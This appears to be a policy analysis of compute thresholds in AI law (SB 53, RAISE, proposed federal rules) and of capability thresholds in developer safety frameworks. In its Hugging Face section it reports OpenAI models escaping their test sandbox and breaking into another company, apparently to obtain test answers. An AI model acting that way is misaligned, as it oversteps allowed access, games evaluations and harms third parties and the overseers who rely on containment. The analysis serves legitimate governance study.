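In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. The Chinese news outlet 财联社 reported the statement on 5 December in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

If this is right, some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, a model from early 2025. They were also below the 2023 American threshold, so state laws that use the same number may not cover them.

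The statement is weak evidence. It gives no total for any model and doesn't specify which operations Anthropic counted, and "most" allows for some models above 10^26. No outsider has verified it. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it was discussing with OpenAI how to pace frontier development, and the two companies had not agreed on what to measure. A company that prefers capability tests has a reason to point out that its strong models use little compute. The claim may still be true, and it fits what else is known about efficiency.

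Outsiders cannot easily tell from public information whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once said that Claude 3.5 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $40 million, with H100 chips at $4 an hour achieving 30 per cent of their peak speed, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it means $80 million, with chips at $2 an hour achieving 50 per cent and a less precise number format that doubles the peak, the total is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. His remark is therefore consistent with a model barely above the European threshold or one above the American threshold.

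OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is generally more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 nevertheless probably used less training compute.

OpenAI's loss data fit this finding. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier, while GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

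The scores may be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. There is also little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. But an artefact would have to be large to hide three years of steady improvement in pretraining.

### How capability grows outside the count

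Reinforcement learning is one way to improve a model without a larger pretraining run. The model attempts a task many times, perhaps hundreds or thousands, a program or another model checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh describes this as a way of producing data. The developer uses computation to find good answers, then trains the model to predict them much as it learned to predict text from the internet.

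Most of the operations after pretraining may go into generating answers, and a developer can count these or leave them out. For example, pretraining a hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model on 50 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^25 operations. Generating 100 trillion tokens of attempted answers, at about two operations per parameter for each token, adds 4 × 10^25. Training on the best tenth of those attempts adds 1.2 × 10^25.

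| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining and training on the selected attempts | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Everything, including generating the attempts | 1.12 × 10^26 |

The developer of this model could truthfully say that it used less than 10^26 operations, and a critic could truthfully say that it used more, if they counted operations differently. This is why the missing accounting method matters so much in Anthropic's case.

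None of these methods counts computation used after training. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of this inference-time compute than the most efficient amount usually replaces about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, it can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase, but this takes 100,000 to 1 million times more computation per answer. A model trained with 10^24 operations might therefore answer some questions as well as one trained with 10^26.

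If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that takes a thousand times the computation costs $10. That is impractical for a service with millions of users but affordable for someone with a single important question. The developer also cannot know during training how much computation users will later spend, so a regulator would struggle to add it to the total in advance.

Distillation lets a developer reuse the computation that produced a good model, the teacher, by training a new model, the student, on its outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar kinds of reuse can reduce the computation needed for a given capability by up to about ten times. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses the same amount to train a student. With the full tenfold reduction, the student could be as capable as a model trained from scratch with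 9 × 10^26 operations, yet both models are below the American threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for a reduction of up to ten times when a developer has reused a model.

Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training from scratch. A model that would have needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations from scratch would then need between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25, which would keep it below 10^26. They warn that most such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings, so the figures are more useful as a rough guide to the size of the problem than as a correction to write into law.

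Developers can also train a model on the outputs of another company's model. Dwarkesh argues that rivals catch up with leading developers within months because they can collect training data by querying the leaders' public models, whereas they cannot copy unpublished training methods that way. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that models with openly published weights trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. That gap is consistent with his argument, but it would also arise if the followers had bought more chips or found the same methods independently. If he is right, a threshold might cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability and exempt those who copy it with less compute half a year later.

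Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They admit that nobody knows how far such training can go without better pretraining. If their forecast is correct, the most consequential model yet might not require a new pretraining run.

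A threshold based on loss would account for algorithmic efficiency, since a lower loss counts however the developer achieved it. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a loss threshold would miss many of the gains that a compute threshold misses. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that use different tokenizers, and developers could manipulate them. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it appears incapable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might miss a subtler one.

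### Hooker's objection and Heim and Koessler's reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that fixed thresholds could soon be obsolete. She also objected that compute thresholds don't account for the many techniques that dramatically improve a model without adding to its training FLOP.

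Heim and Koessler accept that some of these problems are real but think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They see a compute threshold as only an initial filter that selects models for testing, and think no better measure of risk is available before training. They expect more efficient algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which would give regulators time to change the threshold or add other measures.

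Their reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. The developer files a report and runs some tests that find nothing, so little is lost. The reply is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't trigger testing for them. Hooker's objection is strongest here, and evidence since 2024 has strengthened it. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, a filter set at 10^26 would have missed some of the leading models of 2026.

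Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning used so little when they wrote. It usually took around 1 per cent of pretraining compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of among language models. They also observed that scaling laws describe pretraining, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often for repeated counting to be practical. Those two points still hold, but the first is out of date. If most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, a regulator who counted only pretraining compute would have recorded almost no change while reasoning models appeared.

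Compute remains useful for coarse distinctions. Nothing from 2025 or 2026 suggests that anyone can train a frontier model from scratch with 10^22 operations, and a regulator can safely ignore most models of that size. Compute is least reliable as a guide to capability when models differ little in compute. The American order set its threshold only about five times above the compute of existing systems. Post-training can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more compute would, distillation can match an increase of up to ten times, and efficiency gains add perhaps a factor of three every year. Within two years, any one of these can make up for that fivefold gap or more while the model's compute stays below the threshold.

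This problem affects the European threshold less, because it is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models beneath it. A Claude model just under 10^26 would be far above 10^25. However, the lower threshold also covers many more models. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 by the end of 2028, which would give the Commission a lot of documentation to review.

Heim and Koessler argued for compute thresholds on the condition that regulators update them. Neither the Secretary of Commerce nor the Commission has done so.

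## What have the American state laws with a 10^26 threshold caught?

California's legislature has twice written a bill that would have let state officials adjust a 10^26 threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047. Legislators removed the power from the second, SB 53, shortly before he signed it in September 2025. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The clearest test of these laws' scope came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another company and California's law arguably did not require OpenAI to report it.

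### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. On Clark's assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in 2024, so the two tests were then nearly equivalent. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy almost 2 × 10^26 operations by late 2026. The cost test would therefore have gradually raised the effective threshold, sparing small companies without an amendment to the law.

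The California bill would have required developers above the threshold to have a means of shutting down their models and would have made their liability for harm clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the California Legislature's text, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 and show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request. Cloud companies and auditors would have had obligations too, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and several prominent AI researchers supported it.

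Newsom criticized the threshold itself in his veto message. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his complaint that a law for only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". Hooker had made much the same objection two months earlier. The next bill, SB 53, still set the compute test at 10^26, but it required less of companies above it, replacing audits and shutdown requirements with disclosure.

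### Who owes what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that first earns that much in 2026 therefore joins the upper tier in 2027.

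| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new frontier model on release, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
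| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, including how far outsiders took part | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | No | Yes |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation that apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company above the compute threshold must also report incidents, but it doesn't face those fines if it fails to. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines.

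SB 53's duties also start later than those in Executive Order 14110. The order required reports on planned runs, whereas a developer enters SB 53's lower tier only once training starts. At that point it has no model to describe, and the law doesn't require it to announce the run.

California's definition counts more computation than most published estimates do, because it includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. The hypothetical model from the previous section used 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1.12 × 10^26 in total, including those used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. It would probably be a frontier model in California, since generating those answers is part of reinforcement learning. The definition less clearly covers the computation used for a separate teacher model. A developer that distils a large model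 into a new, smaller one could argue that only the smaller model's own training counts.

SB 53 uses compute, capability and harm thresholds. The compute threshold determines which developers have duties. Each large developer chooses the capability thresholds in its own framework, and the state sets no standard for them. The legislature set the harm threshold, defining a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily. For them, the main change was that they now had to follow their own frameworks and could be fined for lying about whether they did.

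### What legislators removed in September 2025

SB 53 was stricter until a few weeks before Newsom signed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists more than a dozen changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had added the $100 million test earlier that year to protect startups, and it already did so fairly well, since few startups earn that much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

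Another amendment removed the Attorney General's power to use regulations to change which developers the law covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so changing the 10^26 threshold requires a new law.

The amendment is defensible because the Attorney General brings the cases under SB 53, and legislators may reasonably dislike letting one official decide both who is subject to a law and whom to sue under it. But they could have given the power to update the definition to a different agency. LawAI, commenting on a draft of the expert report on which SB 53 was based, called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". It warned that a fixed definition would by default eventually cover harmless models,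 miss dangerous ones, or both.

The amendments that mattered most in July 2026 got less attention. Legislators excluded general-purpose models below the compute threshold, which earlier versions had partly covered, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two.

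New York's RAISE bill began closer to SB 1047. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists the bill's 2025 text, along with both Californian bills, among rules that depend on a model's cost or compute. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but CSIS finds that it lacks the whistleblower protections common in other frameworks.

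The faster deadline matters only when an incident must be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the three states define a critical safety incident identically, so an event outside California's definition is also outside the other two.

### The Hugging Face incident

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test answers.

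SB 53 requires a report only if an event meets two conditions. It has to involve a frontier model, so at least one of the models must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. It also has to fit one of four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
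4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories do not apply. Arnold and Llerena consider whether the fourth does. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited financial damage is far less severe than mass death. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

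Press accounts describe the law more simply. KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This overstates the exception, which covers only deception in tests meant to elicit deception. CalMatters mentions deaths, injuries and catastrophes but leaves out deception. Both still identify a real obstacle, which would have existed even if the models had used ten times the threshold amount of compute.

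Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a different explanation: he says California's own report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November, states that the compute threshold kept the incident out. If so, models that had used less than 10^26 operations were able to break into another company, which would be the best example yet in support of Hooker's objection. But his account is second-hand, Anthropic wants a lower threshold, and outsiders cannot check how much compute the models used.

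The two explanations are compatible. On the public evidence, the definition of an incident made a duty to report doubtful whatever the models' size, and the compute threshold may have ruled out any such duty. The legislature had foreseen incidents with smaller models, since SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report them. The distinction matters for amending the law, because a lower compute threshold would have made a difference only if the models were below 10^26, and in that case a broader definition of an incident would not have been enough by itself.

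Officials might have learned little even from a mandatory report. On the state's form, a company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it was using the model internally. OpenAI published about as much voluntarily, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to demand more detail, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar events had happened before.

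Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law did poorly by that standard in July, when the public learned about the attack because the victim detected it and OpenAI chose to explain it. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had opposed the bill, writing that it made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks". Within ten months of the signing, the more practical complaint was that the law required a report only after deaths or enormous losses.

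### Enforcement so far

In the week of 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

That description does not show that Bonta is relying on SB 53, and the law is poorly suited to such a claim. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, but it does not make a developer liable for the damage its models cause. SB 1047 would have addressed liability more directly. Bonta might still use SB 53 for an additional claim, such as that OpenAI had failed to follow its published framework, but he would first have to show that the framework applied to the models involved, which again raises the question of whether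 they had passed 10^26. Until he shows that the framework applied, the suit is weak evidence that anyone has enforced the threshold.

Incident reports are also hard for outsiders to count, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information about them each year.

### What California has proposed since

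On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes within two months, including a duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations on 18 November. They include powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to build its own successors, as well as several protections that legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

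| Subject | Earlier versions of SB 53 | SB 53 as signed | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Audits from 2030 | None required | Testing during training, development and deployment |
| Reportable incidents | Several categories without actual harm | Mostly incidents with actual harm | More kinds of incident, with 48 hours to report instead of 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Included contractors | Certain employees | Would add contractors and former employees |
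| Models below 10^26 | Partly covered | Excluded | State baseline standards for "all AI companies" |

The proposals on incidents would address the problem that Arnold and Llerena identified. The proposals' effect on the compute threshold is less clear. Baseline standards for all AI companies, read literally, would apply at any amount of compute. Yet Jefferson Public Radio reports that developers of "large AI systems" would have to demonstrate a working shutdown, which requires some definition of large. Its list of the recommendations contains no new compute figure. Developers would have to disclose how much computation they devote to automating AI research, but that measures a company's activity rather than the size of a model.

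None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", without mentioning the compute threshold.

### Revenue, spending and other company-level tests

SB 53 already applies a company-level test, revenue, but only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. Some proposals would cover a company based on its size alone. The argument for them has grown stronger as post-training and efficiency gains have weakened the link between compute and capability. A company could train ten models with 8 × 10^25 operations each, use 8 × 10^26 in all, and have no frontier model under SB 53. Its revenue and spending would still identify it as a major developer, and better algorithms would not reduce either figure the way they reduce the compute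 needed to reach a given capability.

The July incident also supports looking at companies, because the danger came partly from how OpenAI isolated and monitored its tests. A rule about those practices should probably apply to a large laboratory whether its strongest model took 9 × 10^25 or 11 × 10^25 operations to train.

A revenue test, however, can miss a new laboratory that raises billions of dollars and trains a leading model before it sells anything. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole" and explains how FRONTIER, a bill in Congress, would close it. The bill's lowest tier has no revenue test, so a developer would have to file transparency and incident reports from the day it crossed the compute threshold. Another test counts spending on AI development, regardless of how the company classifies it in its accounts. Companies in the highest tier,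 of which there are roughly five, would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, gave a company more ways to qualify: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, yearly AI research spending or AI revenue above $500 million, more than 500 AI staff, or a training run above 10^26. The company would also have had to meet a separate test of what its systems could do.

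Four invented developers show how much the choice matters.

| Developer | SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | Any model above 10^25 | AI spending above $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader: largest model 3 × 10^26, revenue $20 billion, AI spending $10 billion | Upper tier | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded newcomer: 3 × 10^26, no revenue, spending $1 billion | Lower tier | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
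| Efficient large company: 8 × 10^25, revenue $5 billion, spending $3 billion | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup: 2 × 10^25, revenue $20 million, spending $50 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The spending test gives the most sensible results here because it covers the first three developers and exempts the startup. It would do worse if the startup had distilled a dangerous capability from someone else's model. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that small companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and it left the matter to future legislation.

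Any threshold may also encourage companies to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports worries that developers will stay slightly below 10^26 operations or reorganise to avoid the revenue test. The worry about revenue seems exaggerated, because SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together and few companies would give up sales to avoid publishing a safety framework. The worry about compute is more plausible. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations, though nobody has shown that it was trying to avoid the law.

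### The proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed federal rules that would cover large developers' models at or above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. thezvi, in *AI #173*, supported the proposed duties but found them unambitious. By October, a bill Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

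On 30 November, Sacks argued that leading models take around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that compliance costs would favour rich laboratories over small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

He has a strong case against using 10^25 as the only test. On Clark's assumptions, adjusted for falling hardware prices, a training run of that size now costs about $5 million, which a modestly funded startup could afford. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, the lower threshold would roughly triple the number of models covered. But a rule limited to large developers would spare most small companies. The dispute is then about how the bill defines "large" and whether that definition keeps pace with the industry's growth.

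Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about how much compute leading models take to train. If Sacks is right that they take 10^27 operations, the existing state threshold already covers them, and lowering it would add only weaker models. In that case, if OpenAI's models were that large, the compute threshold was not what kept the Hugging Face incident out of SB 53. If Anthropic is right about its own models, some of the strongest systems of 2026 fall below 10^26, and only a lower threshold or a different test would include them. Anthropic's proposal would bring more of its own models under the rules, which makes it harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors. Neither has published the training totals that would settle the question.

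A federal law with a lower threshold could override some state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, favours common national standards for incident reporting and for public disclosure of testing. States would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and Anthropic plans to clarify the states' role in regulating evaluators and shutdowns. thezvi replies that the draft is too weak to justify overriding state law. Disclosure and incident reporting are most of what California's SB 53 requires, so Congress could cover many more models than California does while blocking the state's plan to make developers report more incidents within 48 hours.

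## How is a capability threshold set above current models and tested for?

SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own capability thresholds, so the law's requirements depend on documents the companies write. These documents have an "if-then" form: if a model can do X, the developer must first have safeguards Y in place. Anthropic published the first major one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

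A developer who sets a capability threshold has to describe an ability that no model has shown and work out how to recognise it.

### From a harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough to follow one risk, biological weapons, through most of the process. The two steps on warning levels and test intervals come from other companies.

1. **Choose a harm.** OpenAI considers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a plausible, measurable route to the harm, people must not be able to cause it with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.
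2. **Describe the ability that would enable it.** Here it is meaningful help for a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, compared with what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021.
3. **Find a measurable proxy.** OpenAI tests models on five stages of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to release, with questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. It decides in advance which score would indicate that a model may have the ability.
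4. **Set a lower warning level.** Google calls this an alert threshold. It should go off while the model is still short of the dangerous ability.
5. **Test at intervals.** Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic tested whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated.
6. **Decide.** An internal committee at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.
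7. **Act.** OpenAI has two levels of threshold. At "High", it must have safeguards before it releases the model. At "Critical", it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

The proxy is the weakest part of this process, because a model that answers written questions about laboratory work may still be of little use to a novice doing that work. OpenAI's deeper studies can include laboratory experiments, but these are slow and expensive, so routine decisions start from automated tests.

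The halt also depends on safeguards for Critical models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that OpenAI had not specified these safeguards when it published the framework.

### The wording of current thresholds

The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a replacement, but the company still applied the 2025 ones in September.

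| Threshold | What the model can do | Did the company have such a model when it wrote this? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | No |
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | No |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal | No |
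| OpenAI: Critical, self-improvement | Works as "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them | Anthropic already had the matching safeguards in place |
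| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development | Anthropic gives its verdicts in separate risk reports |
| Anthropic: automated research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Probably not |
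| Google: cyber uplift | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated |
| Google: automated research | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost | Not stated, but unlikely |

OpenAI is the clearest about the gap between its current models and its thresholds. It wrote in April 2025 that none of its models had Critical capability in any category, and that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Less than 17 months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, named Astra as the first model the company has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Critical threshold for self-improvement was still above existing models that month, when Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous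 AI risks, urges to set global rules* quoted the company as writing that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

Some of these wordings are much easier to check than others. Outsiders could in principle agree on whether a model had found unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. But "additional expected harm at severe scale" requires an estimate of how many attacks would happen with and without the model, so two careful people could test the same model and disagree. The critical review of OpenAI's framework similarly describes its High cyber threshold as vague, and it describes the Critical one as extremely high.

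The thresholds for automated research have a different problem, because a company may recognise the ability only from its effects. Google's second research threshold applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress is substantially faster than in the past as a result. Google will already have been using the model by the time it can establish this, so safeguards that depend on the finding come late. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by pairing an early sign, a superhuman research agent, with a late one, the faster progress itself. Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed.

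Anthropic has also reworded its research threshold twice since February 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In July, it added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. For example, if research would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools but stayed at that pace with them, the tools would have doubled the pace of research without crossing the threshold.

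Anthropic says it changed the definition because the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect that. This is a defensible reading of the threshold's original purpose. But Anthropic made the change as its models were getting closer to the threshold, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change clarified the threshold or weakened it.

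### How far below the threshold the warning should be

A developer who tests only now and then needs a warning level low enough that a model cannot pass from below the warning to above the threshold between two tests. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as in the estimates discussed earlier. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. A developer who tests at every fourfold increase will test every

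ln 4 / ln 15 ≈ 0.51 years,

or about every six months.

Suppose the dangerous ability appears at an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP. A warning level at a third of that, 3.3 × 10^26, would be too high. A model measured at 3.2 × 10^26 would not trigger the warning, and by the next test its successor could have four times the effective compute, 1.28 × 10^27, which is past the threshold. The warning level therefore has to be less than a quarter of the threshold.

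The warning level has to be lower still if the tests are inexact. If a model may be up to 1.5 times as strong as it appears, the margin becomes 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the warning level drops to about 1.7 × 10^26. A model measured at 1.6 × 10^26, just below that level, might really be at 2.4 × 10^26. After another fourfold increase it would be at 9.6 × 10^26, so the next test would come just before the threshold. At fifteenfold growth a year, the developer would have less than a week to put safeguards in place.

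A developer who needs time to build safeguards has to include it in the margin:

margin = growth between tests × measurement error × (yearly growth)^(years of preparation)

With six months of preparation, the margin is 4 × 1.5 × 15^0.5, or about 23. A margin this wide could set off the alarm more than a year before any model reached the threshold, and a company that gets alarms that early may learn to ignore them.

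Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold margin, which matches the calculation without any time for preparation. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin, because its methods could not confidently predict how a larger model would perform (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic then dropped the number because it considered the science of testing too immature to support one, and extended the time limit between tests from three months to six because staff had been rushing. Its current policy sets no multiple of effective compute. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model or determines that an internal one poses significantly greater risks.

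Even a 23-fold margin could be too small, for two reasons. First, a single upgrade after pretraining could use up most of it if the gain were twentyfold, the upper end of Heim and Koessler's range. Second, progress could speed up. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with effective compute that grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. Effective compute would then grow ninefold in six months, so a developer who tested twice a year would need a margin of more than ninefold before allowing for any error. Developers would therefore have to test more often when AI began to speed up AI research.

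Google may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. It may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous capability. This is a sensible response to a false alarm, but it also means that after an alert Google must examine the model more closely and draw up a response plan, not necessarily add safeguards. Neither Google nor Anthropic now commits to a numerical safety buffer.

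### When a developer cannot rule out an ability

Capability tests are better at showing that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. On a hypothetical 100-question test where trained virologists average 60, a model that scores 25 probably cannot guide a novice through virology work, so its developer can rule the ability out. A model that scores 97 has saturated the test, meaning its score is so close to the maximum that further improvement would hardly register. That score does not prove that the model could help someone build a weapon, but the developer can no longer use the test as evidence that it could not.

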